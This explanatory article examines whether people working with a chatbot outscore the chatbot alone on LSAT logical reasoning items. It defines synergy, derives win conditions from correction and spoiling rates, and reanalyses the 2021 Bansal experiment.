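# Do people working with a chatbot beat the chatbot alone on logical reasoning tests?

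## The question, the test and the meaning of synergy

Human-AI synergy occurs when a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system do better at a task together than either does alone. To test for it, researchers compare the scores of people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. One task they have used repeatedly is the logical reasoning part of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for law schools in the United States. In recent experiments the AI is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply to questions in ordinary language.

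People who solve LSAT problems with a chatbot's help usually score higher than people who solve them without one. This does not show that the person and the chatbot make a good team, because the chatbot might have scored even higher alone. In that case, the person's involvement lowered the score, and anyone who cared only about right answers would have done better to copy the chatbot every time.

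Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, made this objection to earlier research on AI systems that explain their recommendations. The studies they tabulated covered tasks as different as spotting deceptive reviews and predicting house prices. In each study, the explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI alone would have done better than the team. They argue that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it added something to the decision.

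### What an LSAT logical reasoning problem looks like

Two of the three scored multiple-choice sections of the LSAT consist of logical reasoning questions, according to LawHub's *What's in the LSAT?*, and the third tests reading comprehension. Each logical reasoning problem, or item, presents a short argument, a question about it and a set of possible answers. The official test has five options per item, but the experiment by Bansal and colleagues used four. The option that earns the mark is called the keyed answer. Under the official directions in LawHub's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions*, more than one option may conceivably answer the question, and the test taker has to pick the best.

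The arguments come from newspapers, magazines, scholarly publications, advertisements and everyday talk, and few concern law. According to *Logical Reasoning*, a guide from the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the test, test takers don't need to know technical terms such as "syllogism" but should know what a premise, an assumption and a conclusion are.

An invented item in the usual form runs as follows.

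> A town library began opening on Sundays in March. In April it lent a fifth more books than it had lent in February. The librarian concludes that Sunday opening caused the increase. Which of the following, if true, most weakens the librarian's argument?
>
> (A) Sunday opening costs the library more in wages than the town expected.
>
> (B) Sunday visitors borrow fewer books each than weekday visitors do.
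>
> (C) The town's only bookshop closed at the end of February.
>
> (D) Residents had asked for Sunday opening for years.
>
> (E) The library lent more books in April than in any month of the previous year.

The librarian observes that loans rose after the new hours began and concludes that the new hours caused the rise. This assumes that nothing else changed in the same weeks that could account for the extra loans. Option C challenges that assumption, because people who used to buy their books now had a reason to borrow them. It does not prove the librarian wrong, but the question asks only for the option that weakens the argument most. Visitors who borrow one book each still add to the total, so option B does not weaken the argument, though it is tempting because it sounds like bad news for Sunday opening. Options A and D concern the cost and popularity of the new hours, and E only confirms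 that loans were high.

A chatbot that chose B could write a fluent paragraph defending it, but a reader could, at least in principle, find the error using only the passage. This is much of the reason LSAT items suit research on human-AI teams. A person without medical training, by contrast, can hardly overrule an AI's reading of a scan.

The keyed answer also lets experimenters score a person, a chatbot and a pair by the same rule. Bansal and colleagues wanted tasks that paid online workers could do with little training, and they added LSAT questions because these were harder than the study's other tasks, which asked people to judge whether a review was favourable. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) pairs LSAT questions with visual puzzles because written explanations may play a different role in verbal logic and structured argument than in visual puzzles.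 In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) chose the LSAT partly because an earlier research team had given the same 20 problems to several thousand people without AI. Their other reasons were that the test is used in real admissions decisions and as a benchmark for AI systems.

However, the LSAT is now nearly too easy to be a useful benchmark for AI. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models an official test from April 2025, later than anything in their training data. The six larger models got between zero and four of the 50 logical reasoning questions wrong, and stronger models have appeared since. Even a person who caught every error could add only a few marks. To test whether people correct an AI, experimenters therefore have to use a weaker model or choose problems that a strong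 one gets wrong.

### Augmentation and synergy

The standard vocabulary comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who separate two claims that people easily run together. Human augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone. Human-AI synergy means that the team does better than the human alone and better than the AI alone. Writing H, AI and HAI for the performance of the human, the AI and the combination, augmentation requires

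HAI > H

and synergy requires

HAI > max(H, AI),

where max(H, AI) is simply the larger of the two solo scores.

Suppose a group of people averages 10 right answers out of 20 without help. The AI alone gets 15 on the same problems, a score known as the solo baseline. People working with the AI average 13. That is three more than people got without help, so there is augmentation, but two fewer than the AI got alone, so there is no synergy. A report that included only the 10 and the 13 would be accurate, but it would describe the result as a success.

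Bansal and colleagues used an older term, complementary performance, for when a team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the same condition synergy.

Any claim of synergy therefore needs all three scores. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, points out that without the AI's own score, an improvement under AI assistance establishes only augmentation. Missing baselines are common. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a statistical pooling of many experiments, found augmentation on average but no synergy, and it could test for synergy in only 171 cases, against 1,955 for augmentation. Managers can't safely rely on intuition in place of the missing scores. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro observes that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and recommends randomised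 experiments that cover all three arrangements.

### Three definitions in use

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by synergy, and the differences can change the verdict on a set of results.

Vaccaro and colleagues require the team to beat the better of its two members. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) states the same requirement in terms of probability, so that the final decision must be more likely to be correct than either the AI's or the human's. Fernandes and colleagues, who analyzed how people solved LSAT problems with ChatGPT, test only whether the team outperforms the AI.

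In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) define synergy by the process rather than the final score, as gains "not reducible to either the human's or the AI's contribution alone". Such gains may arise when the AI's hints help a person towards a solution, when the two build an answer together, or through calibrated reliance, which is skill in deciding whose answer to adopt on a given problem. Riedl and Weidmann want to exclude substitution, where the AI supplies the right answer and the person merely adopts it. Their headline measure, which they call a synergy benchmark, is the gain in percentage points over the person working alone, after a statistical model adjusts for question difficulty and people's ability.

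The table applies the definitions to the scores above and to a second invented case, in which the person is the stronger partner. It gives the raw difference for Riedl and Weidmann's benchmark, without the statistical model.

| What counts as synergy | Person 10, AI 15, team 13 | Person 14, AI 10, team 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The team beats the better partner | No | No |
| The team beats the AI alone | No | Yes |
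| Joint gains, with the change from the person alone as benchmark | +15 points | −10 points |

The first two definitions agree whenever the AI is at least as good as the person, because a team that beats the AI has then beaten the person too. They can disagree when the person is better. In the second case, the team scores two marks more than the AI but two fewer than the person would have scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call it "AI augmentation" when a team outperforms the AI alone, and would not call this case synergy. Both definitions give the same result for Fernandes and colleagues, since ChatGPT alone scored higher than unaided people. The choice of definition could matter a good deal in an experiment on problems chosen because the AI often fails them, since unaided people may well do better than the AI on those.

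Riedl and Weidmann's definition can hold even when the team scores lower than the AI alone. In the first case, suppose the team's 13 right answers include two on problems that neither the person nor the AI would have solved alone. Those two are joint gains. The AI would have got the other 11 right anyway. But it would have got 15 right in total, so the team must have got four of those wrong. Working with the person therefore lowered the score by two marks overall, despite the joint gains.

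The benchmark is looser than the definition. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that it counts answers that the AI supplied and the person adopted, though they point out that even this requires the person to write a useful prompt and decide to accept the reply. A positive result on the benchmark is therefore evidence of augmentation, and they use further tests to rule out substitution, such as whether people improve on questions that the AI cannot solve alone. In their main data, the pairs also meet the stricter standard of beating the better partner.

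A team can also beat both solo scores without clearly meeting Riedl and Weidmann's definition of synergy. They reanalysed data from Bansal and colleagues, in which teams had beaten both solo scores, and traced nearly all of the gain to people deferring to the AI when it was right. They contrast this with the synergy in their own data. The contrast is not clear-cut, because their definition includes calibrated reliance, which would mean deferring to the AI when it is right and only then. Whether a given gain counts as synergy therefore seems to depend on how selective the deference was.

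The first definition matters most to someone deciding whether a person should work with a chatbot on a test or let it answer alone. It compares the team with the best available alternative, so when the AI is the stronger partner, the team has to beat the AI's solo score. The process that Riedl and Weidmann describe is relevant to deciding how to make such teams better.

### What a synergy score leaves out

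Accuracy on a set of problems is a narrow measure, and a team that fails the test of synergy may still be the right arrangement. Bansal and colleagues start from settings where letting an AI act alone is risky, unlawful or unethical. A judge who consults a program about bail, for example, remains responsible for the decision, however accurate the program is. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a suitable measure in such settings because full automation is not an option. They also note that a simple accuracy score treats all errors alike. In radiology, a few rare mistakes may do more harm than many common ones, and a human who prevents those few could be worth having even if average accuracy falls.

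The score doesn't account for time or money either. Participants in the first study by Fernandes and colleagues took an average of 42 minutes, including questionnaires, to complete 20 problems. If they had beaten ChatGPT by one mark, the result would have counted as synergy, even though few employers would have paid for that improvement.

Learning raises a different difficulty, because there is no AI-alone score to compare with what a person knows afterwards. Learning can also suffer while performance improves. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48 per cent better at mathematics while using ChatGPT, but 17 per cent worse than a control group in exams. *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026) describes a similar pattern over a much shorter period, in which people who had used an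 AI assistant for about ten minutes struggled with mathematics problems once researchers took it away.

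## How a team's score is compared with the AI's solo score

A team outscores the AI working alone when the items only the team gets right outnumber the items only the AI gets right. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison.

### The condition for a win

Let *a* be the share of items that the AI gets right alone. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's wrong items on which the person's final answer is right. The spoiling rate, *s*, is the share of the AI's right items on which the person's final answer is wrong. The team keeps all but a share *s* of the AI's right answers and recovers a share *c* of its wrong ones, so

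team accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting the AI's own accuracy, *a*, leaves

margin over the AI = (1 − *a*)*c* − *a·s*

The margin is positive, and the team wins, only if

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose a test has 20 items and the AI alone gets 13 right. A person working with it corrects two of its seven errors and spoils one of its 13 right answers, so the team scores 13 + 2 − 1 = 14 and beats the AI by one. The correction rate is about 29 per cent and the spoiling rate about 8 per cent. The first is 3.7 times the second, and the team needed a ratio above 13/7, or about 1.9, to beat the AI. If the person had spoiled two right answers, the team would have tied with the AI, and if they had spoiled three, it would have lost.

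For a single test, it is enough to count the wrong AI answers that people correct and the right ones they spoil. The rates of correction and spoiling are useful because they show how the task changes as the AI improves.

| AI's solo accuracy | Ratio *c*/*s* the team must exceed | Spoiling rate that cancels a 30% correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30% |
| 65% | 1.9 | 16% |
| 80% | 4 | 7.5% |
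| 90% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% |

An AI that is 95 per cent accurate makes five errors in 100 items. A person who corrects 30 per cent of those errors adds 1.5 correct answers on average, but changing two of the AI's 95 correct answers to wrong ones more than cancels that gain.

Overruling the AI at random does not help when the AI is the stronger partner. Suppose a person would score 10 out of 20 alone and the AI would score 13. If the person ignores the AI on a random half of the items, the expected score is 11.5, halfway between the two. To beat the AI, the person has to overrule it on items where it is more likely than usual to be wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which each participant solved ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. It plots how often people agreed with the AI's correct answers (1 − *s*) against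 how often they recovered from its incorrect ones (*c*).

### Oracle selection and shared mistakes

Even a person who never spoils a right answer will usually fail to correct some of the AI's errors, because some of those items are hard for people too. Riedl and Weidmann use this fact to set a benchmark called oracle selection. It is the score of an ideal team that takes the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise gives the answer a person alone would give. If *u* is the share of the AI's wrong items that unaided people get right, then

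oracle accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*u*

This is the team formula with a spoiling rate of zero and a correction rate of *u*.

The highest score a team can get by choosing between the person's answers and the AI's depends heavily on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that on a 20-item test, a person scores 10 alone and the AI scores 13. If the AI also gets all ten of the person's correct items right, the highest possible team score is 13, the same as the AI's solo score. If the person correctly answers four of the seven items the AI gets wrong, the maximum is 17. If the person correctly answers all seven, it is 20. The solo scores are the same in each case, so the maximum team score cannot be calculated from them alone.

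Bansal and colleagues suspected that shared mistakes were one reason earlier teams had failed to beat the AI. When an AI is far more accurate than people, people are more likely to fail every item it fails, in which case nobody can catch its errors. Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of unaided people. They add that a weaker partner may still be valuable if its errors are independent of the stronger partner's.

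Their LSAT items left teams plenty of room to improve on the AI's solo score. The AI scored 65 per cent, and Riedl and Weidmann put the oracle score at 85.5 per cent. These figures imply that unaided people correctly answered about 59 per cent of the items the AI got wrong, almost the same as their 58 per cent overall, so those items were, on average, no harder for people than the rest. The teams achieved about a fifth of the possible gain.

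Such independence is not guaranteed. In Riedl and Weidmann's main data, people answered mathematics, physics and moral questions with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Questions that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models too. The correlation between a question's difficulty for people and the model's ability on it was −0.40 for GPT-4o and −0.58 for Llama.

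Two theoretical papers make the same point more generally. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a person and an AI each have some evidence about a question with two possible answers. A person who combined the evidence perfectly, allowing for any overlap, would never do worse than either partner alone, and would do better unless the AI's evidence already contained everything the person knew.

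Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, instead use error correlation, which is high when both partners tend to be wrong on the same items. They derive a threshold above which no rule based only on the partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner. It would be a mistake to calculate this threshold for an LSAT experiment, because their simple formula holds only when accuracy is close to chance and their results exclude conversations in which the partners come up with new answers.

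Oracle selection, too, is an upper limit only for teams that choose between two existing answers. As Riedl and Weidmann note, a team could exceed it by working out an answer that neither partner would have reached alone.

### A theorem about agreement and correction

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, presents a theorem about what a winning team has to do when its members disagree. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has a fracture. The person and the AI give separate judgements, and the final decision takes both into account. The theorem also assumes that whenever the person and the AI give the same answer, the final decision is that answer, a property called agreement.

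Under these assumptions, the team beats both partners if and only if two conditions hold:

- When the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than it is right.
- When the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

If the AI is the more accurate partner, the first condition is enough, because the second then follows from it.

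When a person and the AI disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. If the team chooses the person's answer, it gains a point relative to the AI's solo score when the AI is wrong and loses one when the AI is right. The gains outnumber the losses only if the AI is wrong in more than half of these cases.

The agreement assumption does not always hold, because a person may change an answer that the AI has just confirmed. The two conditions still guarantee a win if such changes are right at least half the time. Campagner and colleagues also prove a version that makes no assumption about agreement. It has two inequalities. The first can be rearranged into the win condition above, (1 − *a*)*c* > *a·s*, and the second is the corresponding comparison with the person's solo score.

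LSAT items have four or five options, which limits how much of the theorem carries over, because a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a person overrules the AI on ten items, six of which the AI had wrong. The AI was wrong in most of the disagreements, as the theorem requires. But if the person answers only three of those six correctly, the team gains three items and loses the four that the AI had right. The inequality in *c* and *s* still applies, because it depends only on whether answers are right or wrong. It also doesn't require a separate answer from the person, which experimenters do not have when people can consult a chatbot from the start.

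The same paper includes data from seven clinical studies, and in three of them teams beat both the AI alone and the humans alone. A team can correct most of the AI's errors and still score below it. In one study, radiologists judged knee scans with a simulated AI that was right about 80 per cent of the time. They corrected 203 of its 306 errors, or 66 per cent, but also spoiled 249 of its 1,242 right answers, or 20 per cent. Their correction rate was 3.3 times their spoiling rate, and it had to be more than 4.1 times for them to beat the AI. In another study, specialists viewing video clips of bowel lesions corrected only 42 per cent of the AI's errors but spoiled just 5.5 per cent of its right answers. That ratio was 7.6, and 2.7 was enough. Their final decisions were more accurate than the AI and than their own first judgements.

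### The same items, model and prompt

The win condition takes the AI's accuracy as known. In practice someone has to measure it, and several choices affect the number.

The AI should answer the same items as the people, because even a strong model's published score on other LSAT questions is a poor substitute. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that Ku tested, correctly answered 94 per cent of the 50 logical reasoning items on the April 2025 test and 99.1 per cent of 633 older ones. To beat it, a team would need more than about 16 right answers for every wrong one on the April 2025 items, and more than about 110 on the older ones.

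The AI's solo score should also come from the same version of the model that the team used, since companies often change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the LSAT study with ChatGPT described above, gives the exact version that participants used, gpt-4o-2024-05-13.

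The AI's solo score also depends on its settings. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can switch this off on some of them. When Ku switched it off, OpenAI's GPT-5 went from one wrong answer to four on the 50 logical reasoning items, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 went from one to six. The comparison would be unfair if participants used one setting and the baseline came from the other.

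The wording of the prompt seems to matter less, at least for models of this kind. Ku tried a bare question, a detailed prompt that cast the model as an expert LSAT instructor, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. On 1,037 questions, none of the eight models showed a significant difference in overall accuracy between the prompts. One small model scored 53, 60 and 70 per cent under the three prompts on the 77-question official test, but 63, 62 and 63 per cent on the larger set, so the apparent effect was probably noise. An experiment with 20 items is even more prone to such noise. Changing the order of the options also made no significant difference on the larger set.

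Participants write their own prompts, which can differ in content from the baseline's. Fernandes and colleagues required at least one prompt per problem and provided a button that copied the problem and its options for pasting into the chat. A participant who pasted everything gave the AI roughly the same task as the baseline did, while one who asked only whether option C sounded plausible gave it a different task. If the chatbot then gave a bad answer and the participant accepted it, the item would count as spoiled even though the participant had never rejected a right answer. A low team score may therefore come from poor prompts as well as from poor judgement about the replies.

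### One run or many

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly in one run, which is the perfect score in the title of Ku's paper, but made two errors in another run on the same questions, scoring 97.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4 made one error in one run and five in another.

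A single run is least reliable for weak models, which also leave people the most to correct. Ku put each question on the official test to each model five times. The six larger models gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 97 per cent of questions, while the two small ones did so on 22 and 38 per cent.

Repeated solo runs give a better baseline. Riedl and Weidmann ran each of their two models 50 times per question to estimate how likely it was to solve each one. They asked for free-text answers so that the model wouldn't get credit for lucky guesses among the options. That is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but a comparison with people who choose from a list should also include the model's score when it chooses from the list.

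Variation between runs also makes the correction rate less reliable. If the AI fails an item in the baseline run but solves it when a participant asks, and the participant copies the answer, the item counts as a correction even though the participant corrected nothing. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by preparing the AI's answers in advance and showing the same ones to everybody. Their AI was right on 13 of the 20 LSAT items for every participant, so its score did not vary. The drawback is that participants could not ask it questions.

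### Why counting the people who beat the AI proves little

If the AI's score varies between runs, its mean score is an estimate. If the scores have a standard deviation of one mark and the experimenters run the model ten times, the mean has a standard error of about 0.3 marks. A statistical test that compares the team's score with this mean as if it were exact leaves out that uncertainty, which matters when the two differ by less than a mark.

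It is tempting to get round the averages by counting how many participants scored higher than the AI's mean. This can be badly misleading. Suppose a model scores 13 on 35 per cent of its runs and 14 on the other 65 per cent. Its mean is

0.35 × 13 + 0.65 × 14 = 13.65

The model's mean score is 13.65, but a single run can only get a whole-number score. The 65 per cent of runs that score 14 therefore beat the model's own mean. If participants pasted in each problem and copied the reply, 65 per cent of them would also beat it. A report that 65 per cent of people outperformed the AI would then be true, even though they had contributed nothing.

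Luck among the participants has a similar effect. Suppose the AI always scores 13 out of 20, and each participant working with it has a 60 per cent chance of getting each item right, which gives an average score of 12. About a quarter of them would still score 14 or more. Some people can therefore beat the AI even if teams do worse on average. A fairer method would compare the share of participants above a given score with the share of AI runs above the same score. To show that certain people really do score higher with the AI than it scores alone, researchers would need to test them again on new items.

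### A fixed set of items or a sample

Researchers can test whether teams beat the AI on these particular 20 items or on problems of this kind in general. If they only want to know about these items, the only uncertainty comes from the people and the AI's runs. To draw a conclusion about such problems in general, they must also treat the items as a sample, because another 20 might have given a different result. Most readers presumably want the general conclusion, since the 20 items are old exam questions of little interest in themselves.

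Recruiting more people does not make up for having few test items. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten LSAT-style problems. Another thousand participants would make the average on those problems more precise, but there would still be only ten problems. The correction rate depends on even fewer items, because it counts only those the AI got wrong. The worked example has seven such items, so a single one on which nearly everyone notices the mistake can change the rate a lot.

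The AI's own score is uncertain in the same way. An AI that would answer 65 per cent of a very large pool of items correctly could easily score from 11 to 15 on 20 items drawn at random from that pool.

When Riedl and Weidmann treated the items in the 2021 LSAT experiment as a sample, the teams' lead over the better partner was 4.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so the data no longer ruled out a lead of zero. Pooling many studies does not automatically account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. Vaccaro and colleagues weighted each result they pooled to reflect variation among participants, but they acknowledge that the weights ignore the number of items, which ranged from 15 to 500.

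### Items chosen because the AI fails them

Choosing items that a strong model gets wrong is a reasonable way to study how people correct its errors, but it also changes what it means for a team to beat the AI. If this choice lowers the AI's accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent, the team has to exceed a ratio of one right answer per wrong answer instead of 19.

For example, if the AI fails half the items in a set, and people correct 40 per cent of its errors and spoil 10 per cent of its right answers, the team beats the AI by 15 percentage points. At the same rates on an ordinary test, where the AI gets 95 per cent right, the team would lose by 7.5 points. The rates might differ between the two tests, because people who see an AI fail often may trust it less, and so correct more of its errors and spoil more of its right answers. But a win on selected items is not in itself evidence that people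 would improve the AI's score on an ordinary test.

Selecting test items based on whether the chatbot solved them can also make the solo baseline too low. Suppose a chatbot has an 80 per cent chance of solving any item. Experimenters run it once on 100 items, and it gets about 80 right and 20 wrong. They choose ten of each and report a solo baseline of 10 out of 20. On a fresh run, the chatbot would get about 16 of those 20 items right, because its earlier failures were due to chance. Participants who copied its new answers would also average 16, and would appear to have beaten the AI by six marks.

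This example is extreme because it assumes that the failures are entirely random. Ku found that the larger models usually repeated their errors across all five attempts, which would make the bias small. The small models changed their answers much more often. Experimenters can avoid the bias by choosing the items with one set of runs and measuring the baseline with another, or by showing participants the same recorded answers used to choose the items.

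### The comparison group, pay and time

An experiment also needs scores from people working alone, and the oracle score requires them for each item. The cleanest way to get them is to assign some participants at random to work without the AI, as Bansal and colleagues did. Fernandes and colleagues borrowed unaided scores from an earlier research team for their first study and recruited their own unaided group for the second. They carefully copied the earlier task and matched its participants, but a borrowed group can still differ in its pay, its motivation or the year it took the test. Unaided scores also vary between groups. In pilot work for the 2021 experiment, people averaged 67 per cent on the LSAT task, while the unaided group in the main experiment averaged 58 per cent.

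Researchers can also have each person answer alone before consulting the AI. This provides the separate human answer that the theorem requires and shows who changed their mind and whether they were right to. Answering first may also change the behaviour under study, because people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to, or may think harder about the problem than if they had gone straight to the chatbot.

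Another difficulty is that people need a reason to check the AI's work. On the LSAT task, Bansal and colleagues paid 50 cents for taking part and 30 cents for each right answer, plus a bonus of $1, $2 or $3 for reaching 30, 50 or 85 per cent accuracy. Copying the AI, which scored 65 per cent, was enough to earn the $2 bonus but not the $3 one. People spent around a minute on each question and earned $6.30 on average. In the data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer. Fernandes and colleagues paid participants in their first study £6.50 an hour.

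Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to report incentives, completion times and costs in a standard way, and the requirement that a team outscore the AI alone suggests why these matter. If the AI is right on 19 of 20 items, a person who carefully checks all 20 will find at most one error. At 30 cents per correct answer, fixing that error would earn 30 cents for perhaps 20 minutes' work, so it would be sensible to skip most of the checking. A low correction rate under such terms may reflect the pay more than people's ability to find the AI's mistakes.

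## The 2021 experiment in which teams beat an AI matched to human accuracy

In most earlier experiments on AI advice, the AI was so much better than the people it advised that the team had little chance of beating it. To see how more equal partners would do, Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2021, in which the AI was meant to be about as accurate as an average person. Teams scored higher than either people or the AI alone on LSAT problems and on two tasks in which people judged reviews. Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed the data and found that the LSAT result may not extend beyond the 20 problems in the experiment.

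### The AI and the problems

The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which Bansal and colleagues trained further on questions from the LSAT and the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools. It was a classifier, so it picked one of the four options and gave a confidence score for its choice, but it could not write a justification or hold a conversation. Participants knew it as Marvin. The experimenters showed its recommendation in a separate pane to the right of the question to discourage people from following it blindly.

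The experimenters took the 20 items from an LSAT preparation book. They had first used questions from online practice exams, but a pilot study showed that people could cheat by looking up the answers. The experimenters checked that the new questions were hard to find on the web and did not appear in the AI's training data. The AI got 13 of the 20 right, or 65 per cent. The larger chatbots that Ku tested would probably miss no more than one or two items on a test of this length.

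Matching the AI to human accuracy reduced the risk that people would fail every item the AI failed. It also made copying its answers a poor strategy, since the AI was wrong on a third of the items. Bansal and colleagues also reasoned that if explanations could not help a team beat both its members when the person and the AI were equally accurate, they were even less likely to help when one was more accurate than the other. However, because of this design, the result applies directly only to an AI of roughly human ability.

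### Who took part and what they saw

The participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had to be in the United States and have at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97 per cent or more. They also had to answer two screening questions correctly before the main task. The experimenters excluded anyone whose median response time was under three seconds.

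Bansal and colleagues report 508 LSAT participants, who are probably the people who remained after screening, out of roughly 1,450 who tried. They report that 35 per cent passed the screening and finished, which would leave fewer than 180 people if only 508 had started, but they also report about 100 people in each of five conditions. The public data support this reading, since they contain almost exactly as many people as Bansal and colleagues count across their three tasks. The participants were a selected group, and probably better at these problems than most workers on the site. This does not bias the comparison between people with and without the AI, because both groups passed the same screening.

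To earn the largest bonus, participants had to answer at least 17 of the 20 items correctly, four more than Marvin did. The screen showed their running progress and accuracy, so they could tell after each answer whether they had been right. They could use this to learn how far to trust Marvin, although seven errors scattered over 20 questions gave them little to learn from.

The experimenters assigned people at random to one of five conditions:

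- People worked alone.
- People saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence.
- People also saw an explanation of the recommended option.
- People saw explanations of both the recommended option and the AI's second choice.
- People saw the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low. Bansal and colleagues called these adaptive explanations.

One of the experimenters, not the AI, prepared the LSAT explanations, because the experimenters found no automatic method that could write reasonable ones. For each correct answer, the experimenter shortened an expert's explanation from the preparation book to at most two sentences. The book did not explain the wrong options, so the experimenter wrote an argument for each of them, in the same tone and at about the same length.

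In the library item invented earlier, the right answer was that the town's only bookshop had closed. Suppose the AI had wrongly recommended option B, that Sunday visitors borrow fewer books each than weekday visitors do. The participant would have seen B marked as Marvin's choice, with a line such as "If Sunday visitors borrow so little, Sunday opening can hardly explain the rise." In the fourth condition, a similar line would have supported the AI's second choice. The explanations on the seven items that the AI got wrong were thus deliberately written to make a wrong answer sound right. They show how people respond to a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, but a real system's explanation of a mistake might be clumsier and easier to recognize as wrong.

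### The reported results

Bansal and colleagues reported that teams in every condition beat both the AI and people working alone. People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 20.1 per cent higher than unassisted people. This gain is relative, so its size in percentage points depends on the unassisted score.

The 20.1 per cent gain is relative to the 58.2 per cent accuracy that Riedl and Weidmann found for unassisted people in the main experiment's released data. That is a gain of 11.7 points, which puts the confidence-only group at about 70 per cent. The average over all four team conditions was 69.3 per cent. Using the pilot's 67 per cent instead would put the group at about 80 per cent, which the other results rule out.

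The pilot included only about 50 people on the LSAT task, but a gap of nine points is probably too large to be chance. Cheating may have raised the pilot score, since the experimenters noticed people looking up answers then. The match was less close than they had intended, because the AI scored nearly seven points higher than unassisted people in the main experiment. The score to beat was therefore the AI's 65 per cent, and teams beat it by 4.3 points, or a little under one item out of 20. If unassisted people had scored 67 per cent, as in the pilot, teams with the same score would have beaten them by only 2.3 points.

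The explanations made no significant difference. Teams shown only the AI's confidence scored about as well as teams also shown one explanation (p = 0.64) or adaptive explanations (p = 0.87), and teams shown one explanation scored about as well as those shown two (p = 0.68). Judging from the overall average, the three groups with explanations averaged about 69 per cent, less than a point below the group without. With 100 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of three or four points, but it showed no sign of the large benefit that advocates of explanations had hoped for.

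Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, explaining its recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should inform people instead of merely convincing them. The adaptive explanations made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but did not raise their scores, perhaps because someone who rejects a recommendation still has to find the right answer among the other three.

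Participants still liked having explanations. In the LSAT task, 45 per cent of those who saw only the confidence score rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 63 per cent of those given adaptive explanations and 66 per cent of those given two explanations. One participant wrote, "I read the Marvin rationale and weighed it against my intuition and understanding." But when the experimenters coded a sample of such comments, only 2 per cent of those from the LSAT task described using an explanation to check whether the AI was right, compared with 17 per cent from the review tasks. This may be because checking a logical argument takes more work than glancing at highlighted words in a review.

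### Where the gain came from

Riedl and Weidmann pooled the four team conditions and found that people with the AI's help scored 24.7 points higher than unassisted people on items the AI got right, and 14.2 points lower on items it got wrong. The table shows these differences, the overall scores and the oracle score of 85.5 per cent, along with the figures calculated from them.

| | 13 items the AI got right | 7 items the AI got wrong | All 20 items |
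|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58.0% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 65.0% |
| People with the AI | 82.7% | 44.4% | 69.3% |

The correction rate was therefore about 44 per cent and the spoiling rate about 17 per cent, a ratio of 2.6. The team needed a ratio above 1.9 to beat an AI of this accuracy. Out of 20 items, participants corrected an average of 3.1 of the AI's errors and spoiled an average of 2.2 of its right answers.

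Teams corrected the AI's wrong answers 44 per cent of the time, but people working without the AI got 59 per cent of the same seven items right. The wrong advice evidently led some people away from right answers they would otherwise have given. Riedl and Weidmann found that teams scored below unassisted people on all seven items, and they therefore attribute the teams' improvement to deference to the AI. The teams achieved 21 per cent of the gain available under oracle selection.

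To reach 69 per cent, people had to follow the AI more readily when it was right than when it was wrong. Copying every answer would have given them 65 per cent, and copying at random would have put them between 58 and 65. If each person either kept the answer they would have given alone or switched to the AI's, then people with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one about 59 per cent of the time, while people with the right answer switched to a wrong one about 24 per cent of the time. No one observed these switches, because participants saw the AI's recommendation from the start and never recorded an answer of their own first. People may have been selective by holding on more firmly to answers they understood, or by treating the confidence score as a warning.

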